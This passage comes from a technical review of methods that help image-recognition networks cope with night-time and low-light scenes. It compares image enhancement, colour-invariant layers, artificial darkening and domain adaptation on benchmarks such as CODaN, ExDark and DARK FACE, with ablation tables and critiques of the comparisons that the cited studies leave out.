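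An enhanced picture could confuse a network because it looks unfamiliar or because the enhancement program has damaged useful detail. Training the detector on enhanced pictures removes the unfamiliarity but not the damage. *You Only Look Around* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors trained this way on DARK FACE, a set of night street photographs with many tiny faces. A detector called TOOD scored 62.1 without enhancement. It scored 63.8 with an older program, KIND, but 55.8 and 55.6 with two newer ones, SMG and NeRCo. Unfamiliarity can't explain a loss of more than 6 points, so the newer programs had probably smoothed away or distorted the small faces. On ExDark, where objects are larger, all three scores were within one point of the score without enhancement.

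These enhancement programs are trained to produce pictures that people find clear, and their training does not reward keeping a face detectable. In *TorchAdapt*, Hashmi, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the detector's errors guide the enhancement. A detector's score on ExDark fell from 78.8 without enhancement to 76.2 with the ready-made version of Zero-DCE. When Zero-DCE and the detector were trained together, the score was 79.1, only 0.3 points higher than without enhancement.

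Enhancement corrects an image's brightness but closes little of the day-night gap. Because it happens after capture, it can't recover light that the sensor missed. Better camera settings can, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-ES.

### Dividing out the strength of the light

CIConv starts from a physical model of how surfaces reflect light. At position x and wavelength λ, the light that reaches the camera is

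E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) · [(1 − ρ(x))² R(λ, x) + ρ(x)]

where e is the light falling on the surface, R is the colour of the material, and ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects like a mirror. On a matte surface, ρ is zero. If the light is also white and has the same strength i everywhere nearby, the formula reduces to E = i · R. Dividing the change in E across an edge by E itself then cancels the light:

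E_x / E = (i · R_x) / (i · R) = R_x / R

The subscript x means the rate of change from left to right. The layer computes this ratio for brightness and for two colour differences, horizontally and vertically, and combines the results into a single edge strength, W. It then takes a logarithm and standardises the values within each image.

For example, an edge between pixel values of 60 and 100 has a difference of 40 and an average of 80, so the ratio is 0.5. If darkness cuts both values to a quarter, the difference is 10 and the average is 20, so the ratio is still 0.5. In the earlier example, this same edge disappeared when the filter had a bias suited to daylight.

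Noise does not cancel in the same way. If each pixel has a typical error of 4, the difference between two pixels has an error of about 5.7. That is 7% of the average by day but 28% in the dark, so dividing by the average makes false edges stronger in the dark. To limit this, the layer blurs the image slightly before detecting edges. The blur is 2^s pixels wide, and the network learns s during training. A wider blur averages out more noise but merges fine details. Because the network learns the width from daytime images alone, the blur may be too narrow for the noise at night.

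Lengyel and colleagues tested networks on rendered objects in which only the lighting changed. Networks with colour-invariant layers were more stable than the ordinary network, and the one using the invariant W did best overall. The layer also reduced the shift that dimming caused in feature maps throughout the network.

On CODaN's real photographs, the layer raised night accuracy from 48.31% to 59.67% and kept daytime accuracy at about 81%, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to about 22. The network had trained on the same daytime photographs as before, so a lack of dark training images cannot fully explain its original failure. About a third of the gap came from how the ordinary network processes images when the lighting changes.

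Some of that third may have more to do with colour than with brightness. W merges all edges into one map, so the network can no longer tell a red object from a green one by colour and has to rely on shape, which changes less at night. The drawback would be the same one seen in the robots that stopped using colour, and tests on CODaN would not reveal it.

CIConv helped less on darker photographs. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it raised accuracy on ExDark from 43.15% to only 45.17%. They point out that extreme darkness destroys much of the texture that edge-based methods need. Street lamps also cause W to mark edges where the surface has none, because the light changes sharply at the border of a lit area and W assumes even light.

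### Recomputing stored averages

AdaBN changes only the stored means and variances, so it isolates one cause of the gap. Lengyel and colleagues found that it raised night accuracy on CODaN by 7.2 points, but Luo and colleagues, using the same network design, found a gain of only 0.9 points.

The final scores are close (55.55% and 54.25%), so the difference comes from the two papers' unequal baselines. The better baseline was apparently already robust to most of the change that AdaBN corrects. The earlier estimate that stored averages explain a quarter of the gap therefore applies to one network and is probably too high for a better-trained one. On videos of people filmed in the dark, AdaBN even lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.02% to 46.17%.

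### Similarity Min-Max

Similarity Min-Max is an example of zero-shot day-night adaptation, which means preparing a model for night without using any real night images. Its darkening program D and the recognition network's encoder F share one objective:

max over F, min over D: Sim(F(I), F(D(I)))

where I is a daytime image and Sim measures how similar two feature vectors are. As described earlier, D lowers the similarity and F then raises it.

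The darkening program can only apply a smooth curve to each pixel. With pixel values x scaled to between 0 and 1, the curve is

h(x) = αx² + (1 − α)x

and the program applies it eight times in a row. A small network chooses α, between 0 and 1, for every pixel and colour channel. With α = 0.2, a mid-grey value of 0.5 falls to 0.16 and a bright value of 0.9 falls to 0.67, so dark areas lose a larger share of their brightness than light ones. White would stay white under this curve, and a second, simpler adjustment allows the program to darken it too.

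Four penalties keep the darkening program from simply producing black images. They keep the average brightness close to a randomly chosen target, prevent colour casts, make α vary smoothly except at the edges of objects, and stop the second adjustment from making the whole change by itself. The encoder is trained to classify objects correctly in both the original and the darkened images. It is also trained to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, a standard technique that makes all features less likely to become the same.

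The darkening program trains first and the encoder second, and each stays fixed while the other trains. In the second stage the target brightness is between 0 and 0.2, with random variation between pixels and between larger patches to imitate uneven light. Alternating between training the two parts, as is done for many image generators, lowered accuracy on CODaN from 65.87% to 63.84%.

The method also helped with other tasks. Accuracy on the dark videos rose from 47.02% to 51.52%, and the score for finding places in Tokyo 24/7 rose from 85.0 to 90.4 mAP, compared with 88.3 for CIConv. Luo and colleagues report that the daytime score on street images also improved. They give no daytime accuracy for CODaN, so the size of the remaining gap there is unknown.

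### Darkened images or matched features

The method's name suggests that it works because it matches day and night features. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method. For the last two rows of the table, they replaced the learned darkening with a fixed formula but still trained the encoder to match features.

| Version | CODaN | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
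| Daytime network | 53.32 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Learned darkening, no similarity objective | 64.08 | 40.3 | 37.4 |
| Similarity objective for the encoder only | 64.56 | 42.4 | 39.5 |
| Similarity objective for the darkening program only | 64.88 | 43.0 | 39.4 |
| Both objectives (full method) | 65.87 | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| Constant dimming of all pixels | 57.96 | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Gamma curve (x³) | 63.96 | 40.4 | 35.1 |

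On CODaN, training on darkened images without either similarity objective gave 64.08%. This training accounts for 10.8 of the 12.5 points gained, and the similarity objectives added 1.8. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, so the small differences between the middle rows could be due to chance.

Feature matching contributed more on street images, adding 4.6 of the 10.6 points gained on Nighttime Driving and 2.8 of the 9.6 gained on Dark Zurich. Labelling every pixel may depend more on stable features in each part of the image, but Nighttime Driving has only 50 test images.

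The ablation does not prove that feature shifts are unimportant. A network that learns to give a bright image and its darkened copy the same label must make their features alike in the ways that affect its output. A similarity objective also encourages the remaining features to match, which the labels do not require. Most of this extra matching was apparently unnecessary on CODaN, which is consistent with the earlier example in which features shifted a long way in a direction that did not affect the final layer's output.

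Luo and colleagues report the MMD between CODaN's day and night features only for the original network (0.020) and the fully trained one (0.014). They leave out the most useful figure, the MMD for the network trained without similarity objectives. If it stayed near 0.020 while accuracy rose by 10.8 points, feature distance would be a poor predictor of lost accuracy. If it also fell to 0.014, training on darkened images would be enough to bring the features closer.

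Another missing comparison is a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary daytime images. The full method trains an already trained daytime network for another 90 passes through the data. Some of the 10.8 points could come from this extra training, though it seems unlikely to explain most of them, because constant dimming with the same second stage reached only 57.96%.

Constant dimming probably helps less on CODaN because it leaves the ratios between pixels unchanged, while the gamma curve changes them. For example, cubing pixel values of 0.3 and 0.6 raises the ratio between them from two to eight. A network trained on such images therefore learns from altered contrast as well as lower brightness. On both street sets, though, constant dimming did better than the gamma curve, so the best way to darken training images depends on the task.

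Worst-case darkening also works only for the network it was chosen for. When the researchers trained the darkening program against VGG16 or AlexNet and then used it to train ResNet-18, night accuracy was 63.52% and 62.28% respectively, below the 64.56% from a darkening program with no similarity objective. The program evidently learns the weaknesses of one encoder as well as something general about darkness.

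### When artificial darkness makes detection worse

Training on artificially darkened images does not always improve detection in low light. In *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, Du, Shi and Deng (2023) trained a face detector on daytime photographs, and it scored 15.2 on DARK FACE. The score fell to 11.6 when they instead trained it on versions of the photographs darkened by a simulation of a low-light camera, which adds noise and reverses some of the image processing. In *DLDA*, Hu, Zhao and Li (2026) found that the same simulation lowered a detector's score on ExDark from 63.4 to 62.2.

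These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who recovered most of the benefit of real dark photographs by adding realistic sensor noise to well-lit ones. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues tested on RAW images, which still contain the sensor's own noise. ExDark and DARK FACE contain finished pictures, in which the cameras' denoising and compression have already changed the noise. Luo and colleagues also blame excessive noise for the poor scores on street images of a method built on this simulation. Simulated noise can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether it matches the images the model will be used on.

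Du and colleagues obtained better results from the same simulated images by giving the detector a second task. Their method, DAI-Net, assumes that an image is the product of two parts:

I = R · L

R is the reflectance, meaning the light-independent colour of each surface, and L is the illumination. A small branch attached after the detector's second layer learns to predict the reflectance from both the bright and the darkened version of each photograph, using another network's approximate reflectances as targets. The method also swaps the two predicted reflectances, rebuilds both images and requires the branch to predict the same reflectances again. The branch is removed after training, so it doesn't slow the finished detector.

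Predicting reflectance raised the score from 11.6 to 20.5, and the swapping step raised it to 22.3. Penalizing the difference between the average features of bright and dark versions added only 1.2 points, bringing the score to 23.5. Directly matching features also contributed little in Similarity Min-Max. The large gain from predicting reflectance suggests that a detector trained with labels alone does not always learn to ignore darkness.

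The comparison is slightly biased against training with labels, because Luo and colleagues kept the original images in the training set alongside the darkened ones, while the detector that scored 11.6 trained only on simulated images. The comparison lacks a detector trained on both versions with no second task.

Du and colleagues also measured the average strength of each feature channel. In the ordinary detector, some channels responded much more weakly to DARK FACE than to the daytime photographs. After training with DAI-Net, the channels' relative strengths were similar in the two sets. This is consistent with darkness suppressing particular features, though the two sets also show different scenes. On CODaN, DAI-Net reached 68.44%, 2.6 points more than Similarity Min-Max.

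### Learned filters and labelled night images

Hong and colleagues developed YOLA, a method that resembles CIConv but learns its filters. It treats each colour value as the product of the surface's angle to the light, the strength of the light in that colour, and the surface's own colour. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so subtraction can remove the unwanted parts. For a filter with weights wᵢ over neighbouring pixels, one of the features is

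f = Σ wᵢ log Rᵢ − Σ wᵢ log Bᵢ

where R and B here are the red and blue values. Subtracting blue from red removes the effect of the surface's angle. Forcing the weights to add up to zero removes the light, provided that it is the same across the small area the filter covers. The detector receives these features together with the original picture.

After fine-tuning on labelled dark photographs, the TOOD detector gave these results:

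| Version | ExDark | DARK FACE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| Fixed edge filters | 73.8 | 64.5 |
| Learned filters, any weights | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Learned filters, weights add up to zero | 75.2 | 67.4 |

The zero-sum rule added only 0.5 points on each dataset. The rule is needed only to cancel changes in the colour of the light, because the formula already cancels any dimming that affects red and blue equally, whatever the weights are. The 0.5 points therefore measure the benefit of cancelling colour changes, not the benefit of invariance to light as a whole. The gain was small, so colour casts were a small part of the problem for this detector, at least once it had trained on labelled dark images.

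These gains also show that fine-tuning on night images does not by itself make the best use of them. The added part has only about 8,000 parameters, so extra size is unlikely to explain the gains. On ordinary COCO images, training a detector with the same addition raised its score from 59.0 to 59.4 on the same measure. The gains in the dark, 2.7 and 5.3 points, are much larger, so most of the benefit is specific to low light.

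### Scores on day and night images together

Few of these studies report how their methods affect a model's performance by day. Hashmi and colleagues come closer by testing each method on dark images alone and on a mixture of dark and well-lit ones. Their method, TorchAdapt, adjusts the image before the recognition network receives it. One part calculates a change for each pixel, another sets how strongly to apply it in each area, and a formula reduces the effect when the whole picture is bright. During training on ImageNet, the adjusted dark and bright versions of a picture must both produce the same features in a fixed encoder as the well-lit original, so TorchAdapt learns to leave well-lit pictures alone.

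| Task | Test images | No change | Zero-DCE, ready-made | Zero-DCE, trained with the task | TorchAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Dark | 78.8 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| Finding objects | Mixed | 62.4 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| Finding faces | Dark | 47.3 | 47.4 | 50.4 | 53.7 |
| Finding faces | Mixed | 52.6 | 47.6 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Labelling streets | Dark | 49.6 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 50.8 |
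| Labelling streets | Mixed | 75.5 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 76.3 |

Ready-made enhancement did far more harm on the mixed images than on the dark ones in two of the three tasks. For street scenes, it lowered the score on the mixed images by 16 points because it also brightened daytime pictures that needed no correction. For faces, it made no difference on the dark images but lowered the score on the mixed ones by 5 points. A test on dark images alone would miss this harm, which would affect a real camera every day.

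TorchAdapt improved every score, but it may not have narrowed the day-night gap. For faces, the gain was 6.4 points both on dark images and on the mixture, in which only 16% of the test images are dark. If the method had helped only in the dark, the gain on the mixture should have been much smaller, so it probably improved detection in good light by a similar amount. This evidence is indirect because the networks for the dark and mixed tests were trained on different data. Separate scores for the well-lit images would show whether the gap narrowed.

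The type of artificial darkness again affected the results. Hashmi and colleagues trained TorchAdapt with three types, and a gamma curve worked best. With the camera simulation that Du and colleagues had used, the object detection score on mixed images was 61.7, slightly below the score with no change.

### Real night images without labels

Real night photographs contain lamps, glare and sensor noise that a darkening curve does not reproduce. Domain adaptation often uses such photographs without labels, which avoids most of the work of collecting them. Li and colleagues reached 70.32% on CODaN this way, the highest score among the methods in this section.

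One method partly brightens the night images and partly darkens the daytime ones so that the two sets have similar brightness. A second network learns to make the two sets indistinguishable, and an MMD penalty brings their features closer together. This raised accuracy from 53.32% to 61.64%, but labelled daytime images with artificial darkening and no feature matching gave 64.08%. Unlabelled images taken in real darkness were therefore not obviously better than labelled images that had been artificially darkened, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

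The remaining 8.7 points came from techniques not directly related to light. Li and colleagues hide parts of the main object and most of the background, then train the network to produce similar features anyway. This could also improve recognition by day. Without day scores, it is impossible to tell how much of the 70.32% reflects a smaller day-night gap and how much reflects a generally better network.

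Hu and colleagues apply a similar idea to detection. They train a generator on real night images to make daytime photographs look like them, then train the detector on the results with the original labels. They also train the detector to produce features from which a separate network cannot tell real night images from generated ones. The generated images raised the score on ExDark from 63.4 to 66.3, and adding this feature matching raised it to 68.8. Feature matching contributed almost half of the gain, a much larger share than in Similarity Min-Max on CODaN.

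The features in this experiment came from real night scenes and from artificial night images made from COCO. Matching the two sets could correct for differences in content and photographic style as well as for flaws in the artificial darkness. Hu and colleagues report no scores on daytime images after adaptation, so the day-night gap may have narrowed by less than the gain they report.

### Real night images with labels

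Labelled night images still improve scores more than any of these methods. On ExDark, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on labelled dark photographs, which raised the ordinary detector's score from 63.4 to 77.8 and the adapted detector's from 68.8 to 83.6. On DARK FACE, Du and colleagues raised their base detector's score from 16.1 to 28.0 without any night images. Adding TorchAdapt raised it to 31.9, while fine-tuning the base detector on labelled night images gave 46.0.

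The results for individual classes on ExDark suggest an explanation other than artificial darkness missing most of what makes night difficult.

| Class | Trained by day | DLDA, unlabelled night images | Ordinary detector, labelled night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 39.1 | 47.6 | 74.0 |
| Table | 32.6 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
| Cup | 50.4 | 52.8 | 75.9 |
| Bus | 86.6 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Dog | 76.1 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
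| Person | 76.9 | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| All 12 classes | 63.4 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Boats, tables and cups account for more than half of the total gain from labels. People gained only 1.9 points, and adaptation without labels did at least as well for people and dogs. Darkness makes every kind of object harder to see, so it can hardly explain why boats gained 35 points and people 2. A more likely cause is that the two datasets differ in what their classes contain. COCO's table class, for instance, covers dining tables, while ExDark's is called "table". A detector can learn such conventions from labels but not from changes to the lighting.

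The test set has only 738 images, so scores for single classes are uncertain by several points, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain gains of 25 to 35 points. Some of the apparent day-night gap on ExDark therefore comes from differences between datasets. A fair test of labelled night images needs matching scenes, as in LIS, where training on real dark RAW images recovered 45% of the loss.

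### Larger and more varied training sets

Using a better encoder may help more than adapting an old one. On Dark Zurich, Similarity Min-Max raised RefineNet from 30.6 to 40.2. The large version of DINOv2, trained on the same daytime street labels, scored 62.7 in the *FisherTune* study with no adaptation to night. On Nighttime Driving the difference was much smaller, at 47.7 against 44.9. The networks differ in size and design as well as pretraining, and DINOv2 also does better by day, so its lead at night does not measure how far it closes the gap.

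Training on more daytime images can also raise accuracy without a larger network. On ExDark, Li and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 43.15% to 51.58% with their full method. Loh and Chan had reached 50.84% from the same starting point by training on more COCO images. The two test sets are not identical, and the overlap between ExDark and COCO may have inflated the second result. Even so, a method designed for darkness needs to outperform a network trained on more daytime images, and most of these studies do not include that comparison.
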